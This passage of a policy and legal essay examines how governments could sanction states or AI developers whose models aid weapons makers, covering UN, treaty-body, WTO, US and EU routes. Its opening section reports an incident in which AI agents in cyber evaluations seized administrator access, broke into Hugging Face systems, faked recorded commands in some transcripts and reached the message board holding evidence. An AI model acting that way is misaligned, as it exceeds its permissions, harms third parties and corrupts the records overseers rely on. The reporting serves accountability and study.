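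The outside inquiry established much less about the developer's fault. OpenAI set the dates and had the right to redact non-public information. The agreed questions left out whether its safeguards were adequate and how training had produced the behaviour, both of which would be central to a negligence case. OpenAI itself supplied most of the public evidence of carelessness, though a company that expected a sanction might have disclosed less. It reported that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, that the staff on duty saw no need to stop the test, and that on 5 July it found that someone had taken over a server with administrator powers. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, four days before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to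 act on. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

The records were not fully reliable. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained faked steps, in which an agent had arranged for a command other than the recorded one to run. All the examples the researchers found were small experiments. Agents had also gained administrator access to the system holding the message board by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied it, so messages could have been deleted before the copy was made. Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely but cannot rule it out.

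Three people also could not read everything, since many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. It made mistakes that they took some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They could not question the main model behind the attack because OpenAI had cut off access to it. A defence lawyer could use all of these problems to challenge the evidence.

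Wijk and colleagues received no compensation except free use of OpenAI's models. They admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgements in drafting, but they stand by their conclusions. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the online forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. METR also wants deeper access to models, transcripts and staff, and accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

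Even with those powers, an investigator needs a reason to start. Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents. A group growing a pathogen in a flat has no victim to report it until it releases the pathogen, so the first warning would have to come from the developer's own monitoring, a supplier of laboratory materials or the police.

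## When the law permits sanctions on a state

Suppose the police in C match the laptop from the flat to the developer's logs, and A's government admits that it ignored repeated warnings. Other governments then have proof that A failed to act, but they still need a legal basis for any response. International law has several, which differ in what triggers them, who decides, what measures they allow and what limits apply.

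### The Security Council

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council can act once it finds a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". Article 41 then lets it order any measure short of armed force, such as cutting trade, transport and communications or breaking off diplomatic relations. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and can be vetoed by any permanent member. A permanent member can even veto sanctions against itself, because the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only in votes on peaceful settlement.

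The Security Council can impose sanctions on a state without finding that it broke the law. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and lawyers still disagree about whether the withdrawal was valid. When North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006, the Council didn't have to settle that question. It found that the test was a threat to peace and imposed sanctions. It tightened them in later unanimous votes, including one in December 2017 that capped North Korea's imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year.

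Existing Council resolutions also partly support a case about AI and weapons. Resolution 1540 affirms that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is a threat to peace. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance*, some governments feared in 2004 that the Council would use the resolution to justify sanctions on states with weak laws, but this worry had largely faded by the time of later renewals. In Resolution 1887 of 2009, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the Council added that it will decide whether a failure to comply with non-proliferation obligations amounts to a threat to peace. Neither resolution sets a penalty for a state that fails to comply, so to sanction A, the Council would have to find that A's conduct is itself a threat and then choose measures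 in a new resolution.

A single veto could block that new resolution, and the North Korean case shows that unanimity can end. In May 2022 Russia and China vetoed further sanctions after a series of missile tests. In March 2024 Russia also vetoed renewing the expert panel that reported on how well states were applying the existing sanctions, which stayed in force without the panel's monitoring.

### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

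Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in Resolution 2231 the Security Council ended the sanctions it had imposed since 2006. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions without a Russian or Chinese veto, so the negotiators tried to solve that problem in advance.

Paragraph 11 of the resolution changes what the Council votes on. If a participant in the deal tells the Council that it believes another participant has committed a significant breach, the Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it does not, the old sanctions return automatically (UN News (2025)). Any permanent member can therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, whereas a veto would normally block sanctions.

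Britain, France and Germany sent such a notice on 28 August 2025. The United Nations recorded 4 votes in favour, 9 against and 2 abstentions on a 19 September draft to continue the relief, so it failed without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a delay failed by the same count a week later, according to FDD's *UN Security Council Rejects Late Effort to Extend Iran Sanctions ‘Snapback’ Deadline* (2025). The UN Secretariat considers that the sanctions returned on 27 September. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles.

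Russia, China and Iran say that the sanctions did not return and ended permanently when Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025. *UN Sanctions on Iran* (Sedehi, 2026) sets out their arguments. The most serious is that the Europeans went to the Security Council without completing the dispute procedure in the nuclear deal, which is annexed to the resolution. The procedure allows up to 15 days in a joint commission, 15 days among foreign ministers, 15 days before an advisory board and 5 more for the commission to consider the board's opinion. A participant may go to the Council only after these steps. The Europeans opened the procedure in 2020, but the commission never convened to deal with their complaint. The Europeans had also rejected Iran's reasons for exceeding the deal's limits because Iran had not completed the same steps.

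The three governments also argue that the Europeans went along with American sanctions after the United States left the deal in 2018, and that a party that breaks an agreement cannot enforce it. Sedehi notes that the International Court of Justice has treated this kind of "clean hands" argument cautiously and has generally not accepted it.

Thirteen Council members had set a precedent for rejecting a snapback in 2020, when they said the United States' notice was invalid, as Iran's foreign minister reminded the Council in a letter quoted by Iran International. But the United States had by then left the deal, whereas the three European countries were still in it. The wording of paragraph 11 favours the Europeans, since it requires only a notice from a participant that believes there has been a breach. The paragraph is less clear when read with the annexed procedure, and no court has ruled on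 the question.

The dispute has damaged the bodies that oversee the sanctions more than the sanctions' formal legal status. The Council's Iran sanctions committee works by consensus, so one objection can stop it from listing a company or even agreeing on an agenda. Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026) reported that the committee had not met in the year since its revival. That same week, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Council for the first time in twenty years. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American draft resolution to renew the expert panel, after rejecting eight candidates for it (The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026)). Britain's ambassador insisted that the sanctions still bind every UN member. Sedehi expects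 that many states may cite the Council's disagreement as a reason not to apply them.

France suggested that it would look for other ways to enforce the sanctions. One option is for a group of willing governments to do the monitoring themselves, as happened after the veto concerning North Korea, according to The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Such a group can publish evidence, but Russia and China have no reason to treat its findings as neutral.

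Snapback could serve only as a model for future AI sanctions, because it restores old sanctions and the Council has never imposed any over AI. Even if a future resolution included a snapback clause, the reverse veto would cover only the return of the sanctions. The Council would still need agreement to appoint monitors and add names to the sanctions list, which is a serious gap because evidence in this field is so hard to get.

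### What treaty bodies can do

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out its own penalties in Article XII, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*. The Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, first asks the offending member to correct the problem by a deadline. If it does not, the Conference of all members may suspend that member's rights under the treaty. Where prohibited activities could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the Conference may also recommend collective measures, such as trade restrictions. In especially grave cases, it must inform the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. No member has a veto at any of these stages. When consensus fails, the Executive Council can decide by two-thirds of all its members, and the Conference by two-thirds of those voting for or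 against.

Members have used these powers in full only against Syria. In July 2020, after the Investigation and Identification Team blamed Syria's air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the sites where it had made and stored the weapons used there, declare the chemical weapons it still had, and clear up the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did none of these things. DW reported that Bashar al-Assad's government had admitted to chemical weapons at 26 locations and that inspectors came to suspect another 100.

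On 21 April 2021, the Conference suspended Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Russia, China and Iran voted against, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. No other member had lost its rights since the organisation began work in 1997 (Quinn and Masterson (2021), in *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*). Members had long known that Syria had used chemical weapons. By 2016, a joint investigation with the UN had attributed three chemical attacks to Syrian forces.

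The penalty was light. Under OPCW's decision *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), Syria lost its vote in the Conference and the Executive Council, the right to stand for election to the Executive Council, and the right to hold office in either body or their subsidiary bodies. Syria remained a member with all its duties, because the treaty does not allow expulsion. Reuters (2026) called the measure "largely symbolic" but also a political signal.

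By November 2023 Syria had still not completed any of the three tasks, and the Conference went further. It recommended that members stop supplying Syria with certain chemical ingredients, equipment that could make weapons and "related technology", each "in accordance with national laws". The recommendation is not binding, but a government that wants to restrict trade can cite it as a collective decision. In the preamble to the same text, OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use and the Threat of Future* (2023), the members also expressed full support for controls on transfers of "software" that could contribute "in any way" to chemical weapons. This creates no duty, but a government that wanted to treat a weapons-design AI model as covered could quote it.

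Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights once the organisation's head reported that Syria had completed all the tasks. In November 2025 the Conference relaxed this condition. It let the Executive Council decide, "taking into account any progress made", and stated that the decision set no precedent (OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025)). The Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal that Qatar submitted and 66 other members co-sponsored (Abdulghany (2026), in *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*).

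The five-year suspension shows that a treaty body can sanction a state over the objections of two permanent members of the Security Council, and can later lift the sanction. But a treaty body can take little away from a state, and a country that shelters an AI developer may not mind losing its vote in The Hague. The recommendation on trade could matter to it much more, particularly if members read "technology" to include chips or cloud computing, though its effect would depend on each member acting on it.

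*Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (Paxton, 2024) points out that the Biological Weapons Convention has no such enforcement mechanism, only the right under Article VI to complain to the Security Council. Russia first used that right in October 2022, when it accused the United States of running a biological weapons programme in Ukraine. No state had used it before. Russia's draft resolution to set up an investigation got two votes, its own and China's. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Almost nobody believed the accusation, but those three states have vetoes and could have blocked the investigation even if the accusation had been true.

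### Countermeasures

A state that cannot get a collective decision may be able to take countermeasures on its own. Articles 49 to 54 of the International Law Commission's code on state responsibility set the conditions, which most governments broadly accept.

- The target state must actually have broken an obligation owed to the state that responds. A government that gets this wrong becomes the lawbreaker, however sincerely it believed the accusation.
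- The aim must be to bring the target back into compliance. Punishment is not a permitted aim.
- The responding state must first call on the target to comply, then announce what it plans to do and offer to negotiate. It can take urgent steps to protect its rights before this, for example to freeze assets that would otherwise leave the country.
- The response must be in proportion to the injury, taking into account how serious the breach was and which rights it affected.
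- As far as possible, the responding state must choose a measure that it can reverse, and must end it once the target complies.
- It may not use or threaten force, violate fundamental human rights or ignore the protection of embassies and diplomats.

The International Court of Justice applied the proportionality condition in a dispute over dams on the Danube. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in a 1977 treaty to build the dams together. Hungary abandoned the work in 1989, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river into a canal on its own side. In 1997 the court held that Hungary had broken the treaty but that the diversion was not a lawful countermeasure, because it was disproportionate to deprive Hungary of its fair share of the water.

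Country C could satisfy the conditions more easily than most countries. It would have to identify a duty that A owed it and broke, most plausibly by failing to enforce laws against helping weapons makers. It would ask A to shut down the service, wait for an answer, and then perhaps suspend A's landing rights or its tariff preferences under a trade agreement. Proportionality would be harder to judge because C had come close to an outbreak but suffered little damage, since its police arrived in time.

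Other countries may not count as injured. Under the Commission's Article 42, a state is injured if a breach specially affects it, as it would C. All the other parties to a treaty are also injured if a breach radically changes their position with respect to continuing to meet their own obligations. The Commission gave disarmament treaties as an example, since each party disarms only because the others do. If A's army had a secret anthrax arsenal, every other member of the Biological Weapons Convention might therefore be injured and free to take countermeasures. The example fits less well if A's government merely tolerates a reckless company, because other countries' compliance with the ban on biological weapons does not depend on whether A regulates its software industry.

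In 2001 the Commission could not agree on whether states that are not injured but have a legal interest in the rule may take countermeasures. Under Article 54 such states may take "lawful measures" against a breach of a duty owed to everyone, but the article leaves open whether these include countermeasures. The Commission described the practice up to then as limited and embryonic.

State practice has grown a great deal since. In 2022 the EU, the United States, Japan and others immobilised about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after the invasion of Ukraine, although Russia had not attacked any of them. Many lawyers consider this a countermeasure by uninjured states. Others say it needed no such justification, because a central bank's immunity protects it from foreign courts but perhaps not from a government's decision to freeze its accounts. The governments mostly did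 not say which view they took, so their conduct is weak evidence that they thought the law allowed such countermeasures.

States have been more explicit about hacking, but they disagree. In 2019 Estonia's president said that countries not directly affected by a cyber operation may join in countermeasures to support the victim. France said the same year that international law does not permit this.

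The argument for letting uninjured states take countermeasures is that duties owed to everyone would otherwise often have no enforcer, since a breach may not injure any one state. The argument against is that a general permission would mostly benefit powerful states, because a small country's asset freeze rarely hurts anyone, and that it would let each government judge its own accusations. The United States did so when it bombed the Al-Shifa factory, and its evidence was later widely doubted. While the law stays unsettled, a cautious government would choose a measure that is lawful whether or not A has broken any rule.

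### Retorsion and trade restrictions

Many unfriendly measures are lawful even if the target state has breached no obligation. After the Salisbury poisoning in March 2018, more than twenty countries expelled Russian diplomats. None had to prove a breach, because a host state may send a diplomat home without giving reasons. A government can likewise end aid, refuse visas or stop joint research with A, unless it has promised otherwise by treaty.

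The International Court of Justice applied the same reasoning to trade in its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had ended aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota by 90% and, in May 1985, imposed a complete trade embargo. The Court held that none of this violated the customary rule against intervention in another state's affairs, because a state is free to stop trading with another unless it has agreed otherwise. But the Court found that the embargo breached a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. The treaty allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests. The Court said that it could judge whether measures were necessary, and that the embargo was not.

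Most countries have made such a promise through the World Trade Organization, or WTO, whose rules generally forbid members to ban exports to one another or to treat one member worse than the rest. If both A and the responding state belong to it, a ban on chip exports to A needs an exception. Article XXI of the main agreement on trade in goods contains three that may help:

1. A member may take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in wartime or in another "emergency in international relations".
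2. On the same condition, it may restrict trade in arms, and trade in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment.
3. It may do whatever its UN Charter obligations on peace and security require, so a trade ban ordered by the Security Council raises no problem.

The words "which it considers" can be read to make each government its own judge, as some governments argued for decades. A WTO panel first ruled on this in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, in April 2019. Russia had blocked Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory by road and rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel held that it must decide objectively whether there was an emergency, which it described as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political or economic quarrels do not count. If there is an emergency, the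 government may decide which security interests are essential and what it needs to do to protect them, as long as it acts in good faith and the measure has some plausible connection with the emergency. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly amounted to an emergency.

The exception has limits. In December 2022, other panels rejected the American claim that a worldwide surplus of steel and aluminium was an emergency of this kind. The United States replied that such judgments are not for the WTO to make, and it appealed. The WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear any case since 2019, so the rulings have no legal force. When China complained in December 2022 about American export controls on advanced chips, the United States gave a similar answer.

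If A knowingly protected a company selling help with pathogens, it would probably cause a crisis serious enough for the first exception, at least once other governments had evidence and A had refused to act. A ban on chip exports to A would be clearly connected with that crisis, since the company needs chips to train and run its models. A ban on imports of A's shoes or wine would be harder to connect, though the plausibility test is not demanding. If the government imposed sanctions before any confrontation, on the general ground that A's AI laws were weak, its case would be more like the American one on steel.

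### The American statute of 1991

National law must also authorise most of these measures, since a government cannot seize a bank account or stop a private export merely because international law allows it. The US Chemical and Biological Weapons Control and Warfare Elimination Act of 1991 is a rare example of a statute that automatically penalises a state for breaching a weapons ban.

The process starts when the executive branch receives persuasive information that a foreign government may have used chemical or biological weapons, or made substantial preparations to use them. The president then has 60 days to determine whether that government has used such weapons in violation of international law, or used lethal ones against its own people. If so, the president must end most foreign aid, arms sales, arms financing, government credit and exports of goods and technology sensitive for national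 security.

Another round follows three months later unless the president certifies that the government has stopped, has given reliable assurances for the future and will let outside inspectors in. He must then choose at least three of six further measures:

- opposing loans from international development banks
- banning loans by American banks to the government
- restricting exports further
- restricting imports
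- downgrading or suspending diplomatic relations
- ending landing rights for its state-owned airlines

The sanctions last at least a year. The president can waive any of them by certifying to Congress that the waiver is essential to US national security, or that the country's leadership and policies have fundamentally changed.

The United States used the Act against Russia over Salisbury. It made its determination in August 2018, five months after the poisoning, and immediately waived some of the penalties, including those affecting cooperation in space and the safety of passenger aircraft. The further measures were due in November but came only in August 2019. The government then opposed development bank loans to Russia, barred American banks from buying new Russian government bonds in currencies other than the rouble, and tightened export controls. It also applied the Act to North Korea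 in 2018, over the use of VX to murder Kim Jong Un's half-brother at Kuala Lumpur airport, and to Russia again in 2021, over the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

In May 2025 the State Department announced that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, during its civil war. From late June the United States limited exports to Sudan and Sudan's access to US government credit. Sudan denied the accusation, and the department didn't say where the attacks had taken place or how it knew about them. The announcement was unlikely to convince many Sudanese, who remembered Al-Shifa. The Act does not require the president to publish evidence or submit it to a court, so the president can list a state quickly, but only people who already trust American intelligence will believe the accusation.

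The main difficulty in applying these penalties to AI is that only a government's own use of the weapons triggers them. A government does not trigger them by designing such a weapon with an AI model, or by protecting a company that helps others design one. (Another part of the Act covers foreign suppliers.) Congress could add knowingly protecting such a company to the list of triggers without negotiating with other governments. Presidents can also sanction a foreign government under general emergency powers without finding that it breached a weapons ban.

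### A state that shelters the developer

Suppose the developer in A is now a knowing supplier rather than a careless one. It offers a version of its model with the refusals removed, at a high price, to customers who make clear that they want to kill people. C sends A the seized laptop, payment records and the names of the managers involved. A's justice minister replies that the company has broken no local law and refuses to investigate. A neither directs nor owns the company.

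A is not responsible for the sales themselves merely because it knows of them, though it would be if its leaders endorsed them as their own, as Iran's leaders did with the embassy seizure. Even without such an endorsement, A has broken its duty under Resolution 1540 to enforce effective laws against assisting non-state groups. If it also subsidizes the company or shields its managers from extradition, it is arguably giving the buyers "support", which the resolution forbids outright. If the weapon is chemical, A has also failed in its duty under the Chemical Weapons Convention to outlaw and punish such help.

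| Route | What the law requires | Who decides | Whether it is open here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | A threat to peace | Nine members, with no permanent member against | In law, yes; in practice, only if no permanent member protects A |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XII | A compliance problem that A fails to fix by a deadline | The Executive Council, then the Conference, each by two-thirds if consensus fails | Yes, for chemical weapons only |
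| Countermeasures by C | A breach of a duty owed to C | C, at its own risk | Probably |
| Countermeasures by other states | The same, or a right to act for the common interest | Each state, at its own risk | Unsettled |
| Retorsion | Nothing, unless a treaty promises otherwise | Each state | Yes |
| Trade bans between WTO members | An emergency and a plausible connection with it | Each state, subject to review by a panel | Probably |
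| US Act of 1991 | Use of the weapons by A's government | The US president | No |

None of the open routes needs a new AI treaty. They are open mainly because A knew about the sales, had the means to stop them and refused. If A had passed a law, investigated and found nothing, only retorsion would remain clearly available to every state. The Council could still act, but it would have little reason to.

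Governments could expel diplomats and stop chip exports within days, but C would have to make its demand and wait for a reply before taking most countermeasures. In Syria's case, nine months passed between the Executive Council's request and the suspension. If A's government wanted to delay, it could use such a period to let the company move its models abroad.

The answer depends most on which state A is. If A were a small country without powerful allies, the Security Council might well act, as it did on North Korea, since a pathogen sold to strangers could threaten all five permanent members. If A were the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are, it could veto any action by the Council. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention could still vote to suspend A's rights, as they did with Syria's, but many that voted against Syria would hesitate to vote against their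 largest trading partner. If the weapon were biological, there would be no equivalent body in which to hold the vote.

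## When the law permits sanctions on a foreign company

Governments that cannot punish country A can still sanction the developer if it meets a criterion in their own law. They don't need a UN vote or a breach by A.

### How a company gets onto a list

The American asset freeze is the most powerful of these measures because so much of the world's trade passes through dollars and American banks. Its usual legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA, which lets the president declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad and then block foreign property by executive order. Each order sets its own criteria for whose property can be blocked. Executive Order 13382, issued in 2005, covers weapons proliferators.

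Officials at the State Department or at the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) then build a file on the company. They can use company registers, bank records, news reports and secret intelligence, and they write a memo explaining how this evidence meets one of the order's criteria. Other departments review the file. Nobody warns the company, because it could move its money before the sanctions take effect.

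The freeze begins when the government acts on the file and OFAC publishes the name. The two main effects are that the listed party's property in the United States is frozen and Americans may not do business with it, according to PRIA's *State Department Adds WMD Enablers to Sanctions List* (2025), which summarizes a notice under Order 13382. An AI developer would immediately lose its American cloud provider, investors and paying customers. Many foreign banks would probably drop it too, to protect their access to dollars.

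The freeze also covers any company in which listed parties own at least half. In October 2026 Extreme Networks, an American maker of network equipment, settled with OFAC for $1.53 million over exports to a Russian missile manufacturer. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) explains that OFAC had not named the manufacturer until 2022, but a listed state company owned most of it. Ownership can also be a reason for a listing. The U.S. Department of the Treasury listed Shanghai Heiying, a cybersecurity company, for its ties to its majority owner, Zhou Shuai, whose property the United States had blocked.

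A listed company can petition OFAC for removal, either by disputing the evidence or by proposing changes such as new management. It can also sue. American judges ask whether the government's record reasonably supports the decision, and they may read classified parts that the company never sees. They usually defer to the government, but in March 2021 a judge suspended the Pentagon's listing of the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company. The Pentagon had listed Xiaomi under a separate law that restricted investment, citing the company's investments in 5G and AI and a state award to its founder. It dropped the listing two months later.

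Some removals from sanctions lists have little to do with conduct. The emergency behind the American sanctions on Ethiopia expired in September 2026, and removals followed, according to Legal 500's *September 2026 U.S. Sanctions Roundup* (2026).

The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what a company can obtain without freezing its money. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company American goods, software or technology, and some foreign products made with American technology. Commerce listed a group of Chinese AI and quantum computing organisations in 2025 to keep the Chinese government from building powerful computers for military use, CyberScoop reported. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add a company by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one. Congress has exempted these decisions from most ordinary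 court review, so a company that wants to be removed has to persuade the same committee that listed it.

In the EU, the Council, which represents the member states, adds a company to the sanctions list by unanimous vote. The Council publishes a statement of reasons, and the company can reply or ask the EU's General Court to annul the listing.

### Three tests

Order 13382 applies to foreign persons whose activities "have materially contributed to, or pose a risk of materially contributing to" the spread of weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them. It also covers anyone who gives "financial, material, technological or other support" to such activities.

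To add a foreign company to the Entity List, Commerce needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company is involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The test does not mention weapons.

EU Regulation 2018/1542 concerns only chemical weapons. It covers those who make or use them and those who provide "financial, technical or material support". It also covers anyone who assists, encourages or induces others "in any way" to make or use such weapons, and thereby causes or contributes to a danger that they will. The EU took these three verbs from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

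| | Order 13382 | Entity List | EU Regulation 2018/1542 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a weapon | Material contribution, or a risk of one | None needed | Support, or help that contributes to a danger |
| Weapons covered | Weapons of mass destruction and their missiles | Any or none | Chemical |
| Knowledge | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Who decides | State or Treasury | A committee, by majority | All member states |
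| Main effect | Asset freeze and dealing ban | Export licences | Asset freeze and a ban on providing funds |

Read literally, Order 13382 covers the developer in the hypothetical case, even though the company had never heard of the five. Selling access is an activity, the assistant's help was decisive, and the order applies regardless of what the company knew. It covers the firm in B for the same reason. The Treasury could therefore freeze the assets of both, even if neither had committed a crime.

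This reading covers far too much. The five also used an internet provider, a search engine and a laboratory supplier, each of which may have contributed materially. The word "materially" might exclude some of them, but the order does not define it. In practice, officials choose targets whose role looks deliberate or persistent, often companies that sold equipment to a known weapons programme. Officials can change this policy, so a developer can learn from the order that it could be listed, but not how to avoid it.

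The EU's test would cover the developer only if the five were making a chemical weapon. It uses the convention's verbs, so it is equally unclear whether careless help counts. In one listing, the EU came close to punishing an omission. It listed a Russian state chemistry institute in October 2020, after the poisoning of Alexei Navalny, partly on the grounds that the attack was possible only because the institute had failed to destroy old stocks of the nerve agent. But Russia had given the institute the job of destroying those stocks, and an AI developer has no comparable duty unless a law creates one.

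The Entity List is the easiest of the three to use. Commerce could list the developer for weak safeguards, military links or running its models on smuggled chips, without having to show that anyone had tried to build a weapon.

Unlike Order 13382, the foreign-supplier provision of the 1991 chemical and biological weapons act requires knowledge. It applies to a foreign person who has "knowingly and materially contributed" to certain governments' or groups' weapons efforts by exporting goods or technology. Its penalties are also milder than the order's, mainly a ban on selling to the US government and on imports into the United States. Adding "knowingly" to Order 13382 would protect careful developers, but it would also protect those that avoid finding out whether they are contributing to a weapons effort, so the model clause's negligence standard would suit AI better.

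These American tests matter less for the leading developers, because most of them are American and the US government would normally use domestic regulation against them. The EU could list an American developer under its chemical weapons regime, but any one member state that feared the US reaction could block the vote.

### Spyware companies

The closest precedent for listing a software company over its customers' conduct is the American action against makers of spyware, which secretly takes over a phone. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put the Israeli company NSO Group on the Entity List. It said NSO had supplied spyware to foreign governments that used it against journalists, activists, officials and others. NSO replied that it vetted its customers and had ended contracts with those that misused its product, Pegasus. That reply was not a legal defence, because the Entity List test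 concerns American interests and does not require a company to have intended the harm.

Intellexa, a group of companies in several European countries that sold the rival spyware Predator, was treated more harshly. Commerce listed four of its companies in July 2023. In March 2024 the Treasury used an executive order on malicious hacking to freeze the assets of Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, his colleague Sara Hamou, and five companies, and in September it added five more people and another company. The Treasury has mostly used that order against hackers and those who work directly with them. One example is Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company that the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Technology Company for Support to Malicious Cyber Group* links to break-ins by a Chinese state-sponsored group.

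These cases support sanctions on an AI company only if it resembles a spyware maker. NSO sold Pegasus, a tool for breaking into phones, to a small number of governments under individual contracts. Researchers had been publishing evidence of Pegasus infections since 2016, five years before the listing, so NSO could not plausibly claim it had not been told. An AI developer with millions of subscribers sells a product with mostly ordinary uses and learns of few of the harmful ones. The precedent fits much better for a company that sells a biological design tool to a customer with known ties to a weapons programme, or that removes a model's refusals for a fee.

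A company can also get off the Entity List by changing its conduct. The US Commerce Department listed Sandvine, a Canadian maker of software for managing internet traffic, in February 2024 because Egypt had used its products for censorship and surveillance. The department removed Sandvine within eight months, after the company had changed its leadership, started to withdraw from 56 countries it considered undemocratic, and promised part of its profits to groups that protect internet freedom. This bargain was clearer than most that sanctions produce, because an outsider can check whether a company still does business in a country.

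It was much less clear why the Treasury removed three people linked to Intellexa, including Hamou, in December 2025. The Treasury said they had petitioned for removal, and an official told reporters they had taken steps to separate themselves from the group, but the Treasury published no evidence of those steps. Dilian and the companies stayed on the list. American investors bought NSO in 2025, but it was still seeking removal in early 2026.

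A developer in Sandvine's position could tighten its safeguards, drop suspicious customers and invite testers to confirm both. This option is mostly unavailable once the developer has published a model's weights, because reforming the company doesn't change the copies that other people hold.

### Kadi and the right to know the reasons

European courts have set a higher standard of proof for sanctions listings than American courts have. They did so in two judgments about Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council listed him as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets without telling him the evidence. When he sued, the EU's institutions argued that they were only carrying out a decision that bound all UN members.

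The Court of Justice rejected this argument in 2008. It held that EU measures must respect fundamental rights even when they implement a Security Council decision. It also held that the EU had violated Kadi's rights to be heard, to effective review by a court and to property. The EU then sent him a short summary of the UN committee's reasons, considered his reply and kept his assets frozen.

In 2013 the Court ruled against the EU again and held that the authority, not the listed person, bears the burden of proof. At least one of the authority's reasons must be specific enough to justify the listing and rest on a "sufficiently solid factual basis". If the authority withholds secret evidence, judges must decide on the material they have. None of the allegations against Kadi met this standard. By then the UN had already removed him from its list, where he had been for eleven years.

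To sanction an AI developer on the ground that its model helped terrorists make a nerve agent, the Council would need to identify the model, roughly when it gave the help and what the help was. The allegation alone would be too vague. The Council would also need evidence, such as logs that match the questions on a seized laptop. A member state that had the logs could refuse to share them because the answers are dangerous. The Court accepts that security can justify withholding material and that a summary may sometimes be enough. A report by cleared experts on how much the answers helped might therefore suffice, but an official's remark that his government "has information" would not.

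A foreign company has weaker protection in the United States than in the European Union. American courts have generally held that a company with no property or presence in the country cannot claim the constitutional right to notice and a hearing. The US government can therefore put such a developer on a sanctions list within days, on evidence that the EU courts in Luxembourg would reject. But European governments could not safely copy the listing without evidence of their own.

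### Published weights and the exemption for information

The president may not use IEEPA to regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials", whatever their format. Congress added this exception in 1988 and widened it in 1994. The examples in the statute include publications, films, artworks and compact disks. In 2020 two federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok, partly because the videos people share on it are informational materials.

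No court appears to have decided whether model weights qualify. A weights file is a long list of numbers that people can copy and read like any other file, and the format doesn't matter under the statute. The government would answer that the numbers are useful because they make a computer do something, like the software in a machine tool. The statute also has an exception for exports that the government controls for reasons such as preventing the spread of weapons.

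Commerce's export rules mostly don't apply to software that anyone can freely download, so published weights would usually fall outside that exception. But in 2020 Commerce kept control over computer files for making guns that are ready to use in a machine, even if someone posts them online. It could write a similar rule for weights that give critical help with a weapon, although publishers would certainly challenge it as a restriction on speech.

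Even if weights do qualify, the exemption protects their movement across borders but not the developer's bank account, so the Treasury could freeze a foreign developer's money while Americans continued to download its free models. Paid access to a hosted model is probably not exempt, because OFAC reads the statute as excluding material that does not yet exist at the time of the transaction, and a chatbot writes each answer after the customer asks. The exemption therefore gives the most protection to open-weight models.

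### *Van Loon v. Treasury*

A second obstacle comes from a case about Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum network that mixes many people's cryptocurrency deposits so that outsiders cannot trace them. The Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder more than $7 billion. Six users sued, and the case is named after one of them, Joseph Van Loon.

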